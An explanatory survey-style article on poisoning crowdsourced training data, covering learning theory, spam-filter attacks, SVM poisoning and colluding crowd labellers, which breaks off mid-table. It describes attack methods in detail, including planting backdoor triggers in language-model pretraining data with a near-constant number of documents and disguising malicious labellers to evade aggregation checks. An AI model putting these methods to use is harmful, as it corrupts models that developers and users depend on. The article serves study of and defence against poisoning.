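# Data poisoning of crowdsourced training data: attacks by contributors, and defences

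## How training data is gathered from many parties, and what poisoning is

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples so that the machine-learning model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker only needs to be a contributor, meaning any party whose data, labels or ratings enter the training set, and needs no access to the developer's computers. Developers assemble many datasets from the work of strangers (paid labellers, users of a product, Wikipedia editors, owners of websites), so it is often easy to become a contributor. The theory of malicious examples goes back to 1985. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006.

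The obvious remedy is to filter out suspect examples before training, which older papers call data sanitisation. The main open question in the field is whether filtering can protect a dataset when only a tiny part of it is malicious.

In 2018, the company behind the browser extension Adblock Plus was building Sentinel, a neural network meant to recognise advertisements by their appearance. Woolford (2018), in *Sentinel is Online*, asked users to send a chat bot a screenshot of their Facebook news feed with an ad in it; the company would keep the image for training only if the sender agreed. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, a security analysis of such ad-blockers, pointed out that the developer has no way to tell a real submission from a malicious one. Older ad-blockers also relied on volunteers, who proposed written rules for a shared list, but another person can read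 a rule and reject it, whereas nobody can read an image classifier in that way. Tramèr and colleagues described an attack using malicious submissions but did not carry it out, and Sentinel was still unreleased when they wrote. A simplified ad-blocker of this kind is enough to explain most of the terms.

### How a model learns from examples

A model is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. The ad-blocker's function takes an image and returns a verdict, "ad" or "not an ad". To train it, the developer collects examples, each a pair of an input *x* and a label *y* that gives the right answer. A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's output lies from the label, and the training algorithm looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all *n* examples small:

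minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ ℓ( f_θ(x_i), y_i )

Each training step takes a handful of examples, computes which direction each parameter would have to move to lower the loss on them, and moves the parameters slightly that way. Nobody writes down what an ad looks like. Any regularity in the examples that lowers the loss can end up in the parameters, including one that somebody planted, and the formula for the loss has no term for who sent an example or why.

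Large language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model reads text, mostly from the public web, and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The label at each position is simply the token that comes next, so a person who writes a web page controls both the input and the label. Vassilev and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens.

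Post-training is the fine-tuning that turns the language model into an assistant after pretraining. Commonly, people write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People also compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant then trains to score well with that second model. The datasets are far smaller than those used in pretraining, and people look at them more closely. Developers now get a growing share of their improvements from this stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

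### Who supplies the examples, and who checks them

Contributors differ in how much they control: the input, the label, the moment at which the example arrives, and the amount.

In paid labelling, the developer supplies the inputs and pays people to label them, often through an online marketplace. If the ad-blocker's developer did this, workers would draw boxes around the ads in screenshots they had not chosen, so they would control little besides the labels. The number of labels one person controls depends on how many tasks they can take on, and they can take on more by running Sybil accounts, which are many accounts with one hidden owner. The developer typically checks the labels by giving the same item to several workers or by mixing in items with known answers. Contractors who write whole examples for post-training have more freedom because they write the input as well. Souly, Rando and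 colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, write that attackers might infiltrate such contractors, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web.

Sentinel collects data by direct submission. The sender chooses which images to send, how many and on what day. Tramèr and colleagues report that Adblock Plus labelled the ads in its Facebook screenshots with its existing filter lists, so a sender would not have directly controlled the labels. Similarly, in malware detection, anyone, including an attacker, can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and anti-virus software then labels it. The developer can inspect each submission, but a malicious screenshot may look like any other.

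A chatbot provider may keep conversations and ratings for later training. The user writes the messages, influences the chatbot's replies without fully controlling them, and chooses the rating. The ad-blocker's equivalent of a rating would be a button marked "this was not an ad". Users choose when and how often to press it, within any limits the provider places on an account. The provider decides which conversations and ratings to use, but there are so many that software has to do most of the selecting.

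Editable sites such as Wikipedia let almost anyone change the text whenever they choose. Other volunteers check these edits to protect the encyclopedia, not any training set, and usually do so after the edits are public. A copy of the site can therefore preserve vandalism that a volunteer reverses soon after the copy is made.

Crawled pages give the contributor the most control. A site's owner chooses the text, the images, the captions (which serve as labels when a model learns to connect pictures with words), the timing and the number of pages, and nobody has to approve them before publication. When Tramèr and colleagues built an imitation of Sentinel, they trained it on screenshots of news websites from all the G20 countries, and any of those publishers could have chosen what the screenshots of its site showed. Someone who only comments on another person's page controls much less. In both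 cases, the dataset's builder checks the content only after it has been crawled, using automatic filters. Contributors therefore cannot be certain that their content will be used. The chance that content placed on a web page ends up in the final training set is called its inclusion probability.

Across these channels, contributors with more control over the data tend to face less scrutiny. Paid labellers can change the least and face the most direct checks. Site owners can change almost everything, and a human may never review their changes, but any one site makes up only a tiny fraction of the training data.

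### What an attacker can aim for

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sort poisoning attacks by aim in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than a hundred papers. An indiscriminate attack, which Vassilev and colleagues call an availability attack, aims to raise the model's error on inputs in general. For example, a publisher who hates ad-blockers might submit images that make the detector hide news photographs and let ads through. A targeted attack changes the output on particular inputs and leaves the rest intact. For example, a shoe company might try to get its current banner past the ad-blocker while other companies' ads remain hidden.

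A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or a visual pattern. An advertising network could submit screenshots in which a small, faint pattern always goes with the verdict "not an ad", and later print that pattern on every ad it sells. The attacker must influence the training data to plant the association, and later the model's input to present the trigger. The backdoor also works on ads that did not exist when the model was trained, and ordinary accuracy tests miss it because test images do not contain the pattern. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the behaviour the attacker intended appears.

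These categories were developed for classifiers, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they fit language models imperfectly because a text generator has no short list of wrong answers. Souly and colleagues, for example, trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The damage is as general as in an indiscriminate attack, but it appears only after the trigger. It therefore helps to distinguish when a failure appears from what the failure is. "Universal attack" is a separate, theoretical term for an attack proved to work against any learning procedure and for any failure the attacker chooses.

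All of these aims lead to the same mathematical problem. Write D for the honest data, P for the poison, and A(θ) for how well a model with parameters θ serves the attacker:

choose P to maximise A(θ*), where θ* minimises the training loss on D and P together

Cinà and colleagues call choosing the poison a bilevel problem, because one optimisation sits inside another. The attacker would have to train a model on each candidate set of poison to find out exactly how well it works, so practical attacks use approximations or simple recipes.

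In a clean-label attack, the attacker is limited to malicious examples whose labels a reviewer would accept as correct. The network in the backdoor example could send real holiday photographs with its pattern in a corner, correctly labelled "not an ad", and the model might still learn that the pattern means "not an ad". If the network instead sent ads bearing the pattern, mislabelled as ordinary posts, a reviewer who looked would catch them. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned data than those with false labels, and regard them as the more realistic threat.

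Attackers are also limited by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing beyond what any user can observe, and gray-box covers the range between. Researchers often assume a white-box attacker, since a defence that works against one should also work against the others. Someone attacking the ad-blocker would be a gray-box attacker. They can download the finished software and take it apart, because it runs in the user's browser, but they can't see the screenshots that other people sent. Attackers who lack the training data usually collect similar data, train a substitute model and design the poison against the substitute, hoping that it will also work on the real model. Cinà and colleagues add that some attacks succeed only if the attacker knows the exact test input in advance, a requirement that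 earlier work had left unstated. For example, poison built around one photograph of a shoe may not work for another photograph of the same shoe.

### Honest mistakes and chosen ones

Every large dataset contains errors, but models usually learn well despite them. Suppose the ad-blocker's developer has 10,000 images labelled by their senders, and honest senders mislabel 2% at random, or 200 images. These errors are spread across all kinds of images, so correct labels still outnumber wrong ones by about 98 to 2 within each kind. With two possible labels and a random error rate η, each wrong label cancels a correct one, leaving a fraction 1 − 2η of the original signal, here 96%.

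Suppose an attacker now adds 200 wrong labels, all on one shoe company's banners. The honest data had 100 images of those banners, about two of them mislabelled. After the attack, about 202 of the 300 labels are "not an ad", so the majority label for this company is now wrong. Across the whole dataset, the share of wrong labels has risen only from 2% to just under 4%, and a test of overall accuracy might not reveal the attack.

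The same arithmetic explains a difference that Vassilev and colleagues report. An attacker who flips labels may need to do so on a large percentage of the data to damage a model in general, but can teach it one specific error with several examples.

Honest errors do not always cancel out. If most contributors fail to notice that a certain kind of sponsored post is an ad, they will mislabel it in the same way and the model will learn the mistake. An attacker can choose where to put errors and how to change them once a filter is in place, so a method that tolerates 2% random noise is not guaranteed to tolerate 2% poison. Certified defences are training methods with a proof that up to a stated amount of poison cannot change a given prediction, or cannot raise the loss above a stated bound.

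### Poisoning rate and poison count

The poison count is the number of malicious examples in the training data, and the poisoning rate is the fraction of the data they make up. For a fixed count, the rate falls as the amount of honest data grows.

| Training set | Rate if the attacker places 250 documents | Count if the attacker holds 0.1% of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 documents | 2.5% | 10 |
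| 100 million documents | 0.00025% | 100,000 |

How dangerous poisoning appears depends on whether the poisoned documents are measured as a rate or a count. If an attack needs a fixed rate, large datasets are harder to poison, because few people can place 100,000 documents, but if it needs a fixed count, a larger dataset gives no protection and makes the poisoned documents easier to hide. Experiments on language models, most prominently those of Souly and colleagues, suggest that attacks need a fixed count. A rate can be a share of documents or of tokens, and the two differ when poisoned and honest documents differ in average length. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, for a total of 420,000, which was 0.00016% of the tokens used to train their largest model.

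Filtering is a very different task in the two rows of the table. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, then among 10,000 documents with 250 poisoned, it flags about 248 poisoned and 98 honest ones, few enough for a person to read. Among 100 million documents with the same 250 poisoned, it flags the same 248 along with a million honest ones, so roughly one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned, and nobody will read them all. The developer could still delete everything the filter flags and lose 1% of the data, which may be acceptable. But the 99% figure is an assumption, and the attacker can influence the actual rate. Vassilev and colleagues observe that filtering works better against backdoors when the poison makes up a relatively large fraction of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks.

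## Malicious examples in theory and in spam filters, 1985–2012

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning from examples, and in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) he added malicious errors to it. In this version, each example has a fixed chance of being wrong, and an adversary chooses what the wrong examples look like. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution of the honest examples and the current state of the learning algorithm. Valiant gave an algorithm that learns simple rules despite some such errors, but he suspected that learning "is only feasible with very low error rates".

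Kearns and Li (1988) proved the suspicion in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors (Extended Abstract)*. The full proof is in their 1993 journal paper, *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*.

### The limit on malicious examples

Suppose a developer wants a spam filter that errs on less than a fraction ε of spam and on less than a fraction ε of legitimate mail. Kearns and Li proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee this unless the malicious share β of the examples satisfies

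β < ε / (1 + ε)

The limit holds for any amount of data and computing power. It requires only that two of the possible rules overlap as shown below.

Suppose ε = 5% and every email is a scam, a personal letter, a newsletter or an invitation. Rule A counts scams and newsletters as spam, while rule B counts scams and invitations as spam, so the rules disagree only on newsletters and invitations. Whichever rule is true, 95% of honest spam consists of scams. The remaining 5% is newsletters if rule A is true, or invitations if rule B is true.

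The attacker knows the true rule and imitates the other one. If A is true, the attacker adds invitations labelled "spam". If B is true, the attacker adds newsletters labelled "spam". With 100 malicious examples among 2,100, the learner receives the following:

| Examples labelled "spam" | If rule A is true | If rule B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 1,900, honest | 1,900, honest |
| Newsletters | 100, honest | 100, malicious |
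| Invitations | 100, malicious | 100, honest |

The attacker does the same with the examples labelled "legitimate", so the two datasets are identical and any algorithm must treat newsletters the same way in both cases. If it calls them spam and B is true, it gets 5% of legitimate mail wrong. If it calls them legitimate and A is true, it misses 5% of the spam. Either way, the error reaches ε in one of the two cases.

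In general, honest examples of the disputed kind make up a share (1 − β)ε of the data, and malicious ones a share β. The attacker wins when these shares are equal, which gives β = ε/(1 + ε), or 0.05/1.05 ≈ 4.8% here. An attacker who controls a larger share can submit honest examples for the remainder.

More data would not help, because every row of the table would grow in proportion. Filtering based only on the examples would not help either, because such a filter counts as part of the learning algorithm under the theorem. The developer would need information from outside the data, such as who sent each example.

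The limit is close to the best possible. Kearns and Li also showed that if β is below ε/4 (1.25% in the example), a learner with enough data can succeed by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, at least when the number of possible rules is finite. Finding that rule may take impractically long. The amount of data needed also grows quickly near the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that when the malicious share is Δ below the limit, a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures how flexible the set of rules is. Moving from one percentage point below the limit to a tenth of a point multiplies the first term by 100.

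Random errors are far less harmful than malicious ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts malicious noise with random label flips, which many efficient algorithms can tolerate at any rate below one half. A learner is more vulnerable to malicious examples when it sees only one kind of example. For rules that require several yes-or-no features to hold at once, Kearns and Li showed that a learner that sees only positive examples can tolerate a malicious share of less than ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error and n is the number of features. With 100 features and a target error of 5%, the limit is about 0.05%.

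### An attacker who wants one mistake

Kearns and Li count a learner as successful if its overall error stays below ε. A targeted attack can work even when the learner meets this standard, because a model that is 95% accurate can still misclassify one particular email every time.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) analyses an attacker who sees the training data and the test input, and may then replace a fraction η of the training examples. If some rule fits the honest data perfectly, the best achievable error is proportional to d·η, where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) gives an intuition for the factor d. If the data consists of d unrelated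 groups of equal size, an attacker who knows which group the test input belongs to can put all the malicious examples in that group, where they make up d times as large a share as they do of the whole dataset.

Chornomaz and colleagues also settled the harder case, in which no rule fits the data perfectly and the attacker can add an error of roughly √(d·η). With d = 10 and η = 0.1%, and ignoring constant factors, the attacker can cause errors on about 1% of inputs when some rule fits perfectly and on an additional 10% when none does. A learner can hold the damage to this level only by making some of its choices at random; otherwise, the attacker can push the error close to 100% with a small η.

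Hanneke and colleagues cite a more encouraging result, a 2021 proof by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody. It shows that if the malicious share of a dataset shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, a suitable learner's error can also shrink to zero, even when the attacker knows the test input. A fixed number of poisoned examples in a growing dataset meets that condition. But the proof covers specially designed learners, and more data did not give this protection to the language models that Souly and colleagues trained in the ordinary way.

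### Spam filters that learn from their users' mail

By 2004, most widely used spam filters learned from the mail their users had received which words indicate spam. Anyone who could email a user could therefore contribute to the filter's training set.

The programmer Paul Graham, who had popularised the method in 2002, argued that spammers could not disguise their messages with innocent words, because the most innocent words differ from one person to the next. John Graham-Cumming, the developer of the filter POPFile, tested this and presented the results at a conference in 2004. Adding random words to a short spam message got only 0.04% of the messages delivered (Graham-Cumming, 2006, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*). He then sent 10,000 such messages to one user, each with a hidden image that let him detect when the message got through. He trained a second filter on the results, and it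 found a small set of words that got spam past the first. Skip Montanaro objected that the victim's public posts would have supplied the words (quoted in Graham-Cumming, 2004, *spam classification breaker*), so an attacker might not need to send so many emails.

People called such tricks "Bayesian poisoning", but in these two tests Graham-Cumming changed only the spam, not the victim's filter. Stern, Mason and Shepherd attacked the training data in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004). Using a collection of 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails, they added about a hundred common English words to every spam message in both the training set and the test set. The share of messages in the spam folder that really were spam fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, and the number of legitimate messages wrongly rejected rose from roughly 90 to about 235. If laboratory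 attacks count, the NIST taxonomy's date of 2006 for the first known poisoning attack is therefore too late.

Stern and colleagues pointed out that the attack needed all the major spammers to cooperate. Poisoned messages were less likely to reach anyone, so each spammer would do better by leaving the work to the others. Stern and colleagues also expected the attack to be weaker against filters that had already learned from more clean mail.

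Graham-Cumming's own poisoning attempt, in 2006, was even weaker. His filter retrained itself on every message it classified, and it scored a word by the share of spam messages that contained it. He sent it spam messages that each contained a single made-up word, which raised the total number of spam messages and lowered the score of every real spam word. After 341,700 of these messages, which made up 97% of all the mail, 101 of 3,417 real spam emails got through, compared with about seven before.

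### The attacks on SpamBayes

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter reject legitimate mail. They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. A user who keeps losing real messages will switch the filter off, which lets all the spam through.

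SpamBayes gives each token a spam score. Write N_S and N_H for the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) for the numbers of each that contain the token w. The raw score is

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / ( N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w) )

If the training set contains as much spam as legitimate mail, the score of a token w is the share of emails containing w that are spam. SpamBayes then pulls the scores of rare tokens towards a default value, because a few emails are weak evidence. To judge a new email, it takes up to 150 of the email's tokens with scores furthest from 0.5 and uses a statistical test to combine those scores into one number between 0 and 1. The email counts as legitimate if the number is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

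Suppose the training set has 5,000 emails of each kind, and the word "invoice" appears in 50 legitimate emails and 2 spam emails. Its raw score is 2/52, or about 0.04. The attacker now sends 101 emails that contain the word, and the user or the software correctly marks them as spam. The score rises to about 0.67, so the word now counts against an email instead of in its favour. The attacker controls only 1% of the mail, but about two thirds of the emails containing "invoice". The score of a more common word is harder to change. If "invoice" had appeared in 500 legitimate emails and 20 spam emails, the same attack would have raised its score only from 0.04 to 0.19.

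One attack email can corrupt a filter's scores for thousands of words. Nelson and colleagues observed that adding a word to the attack does not weaken its effect on the other words, and that raising a word's spam score never makes an email look more legitimate. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail would therefore do best to include every word. The dictionary attack, which is indiscriminate, approximates this with a list of English words, either the 98,568 entries of a spelling dictionary or the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. In the focused attack, which is targeted, the attacker wants to block a particular email and includes only words likely to appear in it. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who sends a customer spam containing competitors' names and products so that the customer will miss their bids.

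Both are clean-label attacks, because the poisoned emails are spam and are labelled as spam. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of each email but could not freely choose its headers, and that nobody would inspect the training data to remove attack emails.

Nelson and colleagues tested the dictionary attack on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. With 101 attack emails, the Usenet version caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The spelling dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings. The attack emails made up only 1% of the emails, but they were enormous. They report that 204 attack emails held 6.4 times as many tokens as the original dataset, so the 101 emails must have accounted for about three quarters of all tokens. A limit on the length of training emails would have removed them, although the attacker could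 have sent more, shorter emails instead.

The focused attack needs less text but more knowledge of the target email. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000, about 6% (they write 16%, which doesn't match their counts). When the attacker correctly guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Twenty targets are too few for precise percentages, but the attack clearly works with partial knowledge, because a correctly guessed word helps it far more than a missed word hurts it.

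These figures apply to a word-counting filter from 2008, not to the filters in use today. But the weakness is not limited to that program, and spammers later tried to skew Gmail's filter through its training data.

### Rejecting examples that lower accuracy

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which tests each example before the filter learns from it:

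1. Draw 20 emails at random as a small training set and another 50 as a validation set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails, and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more of the 50 validation emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with new draws, five times in all, and average the results.
5. Discard the candidate if it does significant harm on average.

The small training set is useful because one email among 21 has a visible effect that it would not have among 10,000. On average, every dictionary attack email reduced the number of correctly accepted legitimate emails by at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two values caught all the attack emails and wrongly rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam emails. Nelson and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and they chose the threshold after seeing the results.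 An attacker who knew the threshold could try to send emails that each do slightly less damage.

On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested building RONI into the program. Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that he already did something similar intuitively when he trained his filter by hand.

RONI failed against the focused attack. It could not tell the attack emails from ordinary spam, because the email they were meant to block had not yet arrived and so could not be in the validation set. Similar emails may be missing too. Any defence that judges training examples by their effect on held-out accuracy has this problem, because a targeted attack does very little harm to overall accuracy. A larger validation set helps only if it happens to include inputs like the target, and the defender does not know what the target is.

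A second defence changed the filter's thresholds rather than its training data. The dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so Nelson and colleagues set new thresholds using the scores of held-out emails. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the emails. Later researchers developed more elaborate ways to filter training data, and others found attacks that defeated them.

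### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

The attacks on SpamBayes relied on knowing how the filter counts words. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) instead computed the malicious training points. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between them. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the training points on the margin or on its wrong side, so a single new point in the right place can shift it.

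Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker one training point with a fixed, false label y_c and asked where to put it. The attacker holds a separate validation set of inputs x_k with labels y_k, each +1 or −1, and solves

choose x_c to maximise L(x_c) = Σ_k max( 0, 1 − y_k · f(x_k) ), where f is the SVM trained on the honest data plus (x_c, y_c)

This is the bilevel problem from the previous section with only one malicious example. L is the hinge loss, a smoother substitute for the number of errors, and it grows as validation points move to the wrong side of the boundary.

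Retraining the SVM for every possible position is hopeless for an image with 784 pixels, so Biggio and colleagues worked out how the trained SVM responds to a small movement of the point. An SVM's output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, plus an offset b. At the end of training, the weights α satisfy a set of equations: every support vector on the margin lies exactly on it, and the weights of the two classes balance. If the attack point moves slightly, the weights and the offset must change so that the equations still hold. Solving for those changes takes one system of linear equations. For a movement in direction u, the margin g_k of validation point k changes by

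∂g_k/∂u = Q_ks · ∂α/∂u + (∂Q_kc/∂u) · α_c + y_k · ∂b/∂u

where Q contains the similarities between points, with signs set by their labels, s stands for the support vectors on the margin and c for the attack point. The first term is the effect of the other points' changed weights, the second is the direct effect of moving the attack point, and the third comes from the offset. Adding up these changes over the validation points that contribute to the loss gives the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

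The attacker copies an honest example and flips its label, then moves the copy a small step along the gradient of the loss, updates the SVM and repeats until the loss stops growing noticeably. The steps must be small because the equations hold only while the same points remain support vectors. If the attack point's weight, α_c, falls to zero, the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls. The loss has many local peaks, so the method finds a good position but not necessarily the best one.

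Biggio and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using SVMs trained on 100 images each to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs they show, adding one attack image, about 1% of the training data, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. A mislabelled image that had not been optimised did much less damage. As the attack progressed, the image began to look like a blend of the two digits; for example, the lower part of a 7 labelled "1" straightened. Adding more attack images raised the error further, although the results varied a lot between runs.

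Kearns and Li's positive result suggests that a 1% malicious share need not cause more than about 4% error, given enough data and a rule that fits the honest examples. The SVM did much worse, though the comparison is loose because it had only 100 examples and no such guarantee. An SVM's training loss also increases with a point's distance from the correct side, rather than counting every misclassified point equally, so one badly placed point can outweigh many honest ones.

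Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the training data, an assumption they called generally unrealistic. The attack is also indiscriminate. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a follow-up, describes its goal as making the classifier get as many test inputs wrong as possible, so a check on held-out accuracy like RONI would have a good chance of detecting the malicious point. The limitation Biggio and colleagues stressed most was that the attack needs a false label, so the version they built works only where the attacker can supply the label as well as the input. An attacker can send a spam filter's user any message, but the user decides whether to call it spam.

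## Attacks on labels bought from a crowd, 2008–2021

The attack by Biggio and colleagues needs false labels, and a paid labeller can supply them as part of the job. In 2008, Snow, O'Connor, Jurafsky and Ng showed that crowd workers could match experts at several language-labelling tasks, and marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk became a cheap and popular source of training labels. Individual workers make mistakes, so the buyer of the labels, known as the requester, usually gives each item to several workers and combines their answers. An attacker therefore has to change the combined answer to get a false label into the training data.

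### How requesters combine answers

The simplest method is a majority vote. If five workers label each image independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is wrong on 5.8% of images. But a majority vote counts a careless worker's answer as much as a careful worker's.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rate without knowing any true answers. They had medical records in mind, but requesters later adopted the method widely for crowdsourcing. In the version for two labels, 1 and 0, each worker k has two unknown accuracies: a_k is the chance of answering 1 when the truth is 1, and b_k is the chance of answering 0 when the truth is 0. The method alternates between two steps:

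1. Estimate the labels. Using the current accuracies, compute for each item m the probability ω_m that its true label is 1, given all the answers it received.
2. Estimate the workers. Using the current probabilities, recompute each worker's accuracies. For example, a_k = Σ ω_m · x_km / Σ ω_m, where x_km is worker k's answer on item m and the sums run over the items that worker labelled.

The computation can start from the majority vote, and it repeats until the numbers stop changing. An item then gets the label 1 if ω_m is above 0.5.

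If both labels are equally common and a worker has the same accuracy *a* on each, the first step is a weighted vote in which that worker's answer has weight ln(a / (1 − a)). An accuracy of 80% gives a weight of 1.39, and 95% gives 2.94. Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero. Below 50% accuracy the weight is negative, so the answer counts as evidence for the opposite label.

### Two colluders among five workers

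Suppose five workers label a large set of images as "ad" or "not an ad". Three are honest, and each is right 80% of the time. The other two work together and always know the right answer. If these two give the wrong answer on every image, the majority is wrong whenever at least one honest worker makes a mistake, which happens on 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of images.

Weighting defeats these colluders. Measured against the majority's labels, the honest workers appear to be right on 71% of images and the colluders on 49%. The colluders' answers now have almost no weight, so the next set of labels follows the majority of the honest workers. Measured against those labels, the honest workers score 84% and the colluders 10%. The colluders' weights are now clearly negative, and after further rounds the method labels every image correctly by reversing their answers. (This arithmetic treats each image's likeliest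 label as certain, which the real method does not do.)

Suppose instead that the colluders lie only about one shoe company's banners, which make up 5% of the images, and label everything else correctly. They match the majority's labels on about 97% of images, so each colluder gets a weight of about 3.4, compared with about 1.4 for each honest worker. Together the colluders outweigh the three honest workers by 6.7 to 4.2, even when all three agree. From then on, the colluders decide every label, so their measured accuracy rises to 100% and the honest workers' falls to 77%.

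| Workers | Wrong labels under majority vote | Wrong labels under weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Five honest | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Three honest, two who always lie | 48.8% | 0% |
| Three honest, two who lie about the banners | 48.8% of banners, 0.8% of other images | 100% of banners, 0% of other images |

In the last case, weighting gets only 5% of all labels wrong, slightly fewer than with five honest workers. A check on overall accuracy would therefore make the colluders appear helpful, and such checks also miss other targeted attacks.

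The method fails because it assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. This is roughly true of careless workers, so when several of them agree they are probably right. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Collusion-Proof Result Inference in Crowdsourcing*, point out that real crowds often break this assumption. Two honest workers who each ask the same language model for the answers would also break it.

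### Attackers who pass for good workers

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, worked out which answers colluders should give to do the most damage to Dawid and Skene's method. Their attacker knows every honest worker's labels and chooses the malicious labels to maximise

(number of items whose final label changes) + λ · (sum of the malicious workers' estimated accuracies)

where λ sets how much the disguise matters. This is a bilevel problem like the one for support vector machines. Miao and colleagues solved it approximately by running the aggregation, adjusting each malicious label slightly in the direction that raises the total, and repeating. The malicious workers end up agreeing with the crowd on items whose labels they are unlikely to change, which gives them more weight on the vulnerable ones.

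The attack was most effective on a set of 2,134 face images that 64 workers had sorted into genuine and other smiles. When 27% of the workers were malicious, the attack changed nearly half of the final labels. Malicious workers who instead answered at random or always contradicted the crowd had little effect. Two malicious workers, about 3% of the total, changed more than 10% of the final labels by labelling 250 images each, fewer than the average honest worker. Their 500 labels made up less than 3% of all labels. In a separate test with 5% malicious workers, the malicious workers' estimated accuracies were high compared with those of the honest workers.

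The results varied greatly between datasets. On 1,000 tweets that workers had sorted by sentiment, the attack changed no more than about 2% of labels, even when 27% of workers were malicious. Each tweet had 20 honest labels, compared with about eight for each smile, so buying more labels per item probably helps. Task difficulty probably matters too, because the attack changed fewer labels on product comparisons than on the smiles, even though each comparison had only three honest labels.

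Miao and colleagues counted the labels their attack changed, some of which may have been wrong to begin with. They also made the strong assumption that the attacker knows all the honest labels. However, with 3% malicious workers, the attack still beat the simpler attacks when the attacker knew the labels of only 30% of the items. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* later described an attack that doesn't require knowing the aggregation method and lets the malicious workers choose which items to label.

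### Attacks on numerical ratings

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied labels that are numbers, such as a temperature or a score for how strongly a text expresses an emotion. One of the methods they attacked, Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous Data (CRH), uses a weighted average of the workers' values as the final value for an item. Worker u has the weight

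w_u = log( total squared distance of all workers / squared distance of worker u )

where the squared distance adds up the squared gaps between a worker's values and the final values. Like Dawid and Skene's method, CRH alternates between estimating the final values and the weights. The formula does not divide by the number of items a worker rated, so workers who rate few items tend to get high weights, which may help an attacker who rates only a few targets. The other method, the Gaussian Truth Model (GTM), estimates a variance for each worker and gives less weight to workers with a high variance.

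The attacker picks a set T of target items and chooses the malicious values to maximise the average squared shift in the final values:

(1/|T|) · Σ_{t in T} ( x̂_t − x_t )²

where x_t is the final value without the malicious workers and x̂_t is the value with them. Each malicious value must lie between the lowest and highest honest values for the item, so a check for outliers would not find it. The attack runs the aggregation, moves each malicious value in the direction that increases the shift, and repeats. Where it has little chance of shifting an item, the malicious workers stay close to the honest ones, which raises their weight on other targets. With 20% malicious workers, the malicious workers ended up with higher weights than the honest ones.

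Fang and colleagues used three datasets. The "workers" in the weather data supplied temperature forecasts that came from forecasting services.

| Dataset | Honest workers | Items | Values | Target items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 500 | 4,000 | 50,000 | 400 |
| Emotion (texts scored from −100 to 100) | 38 | 700 | 7,000 | 60 |
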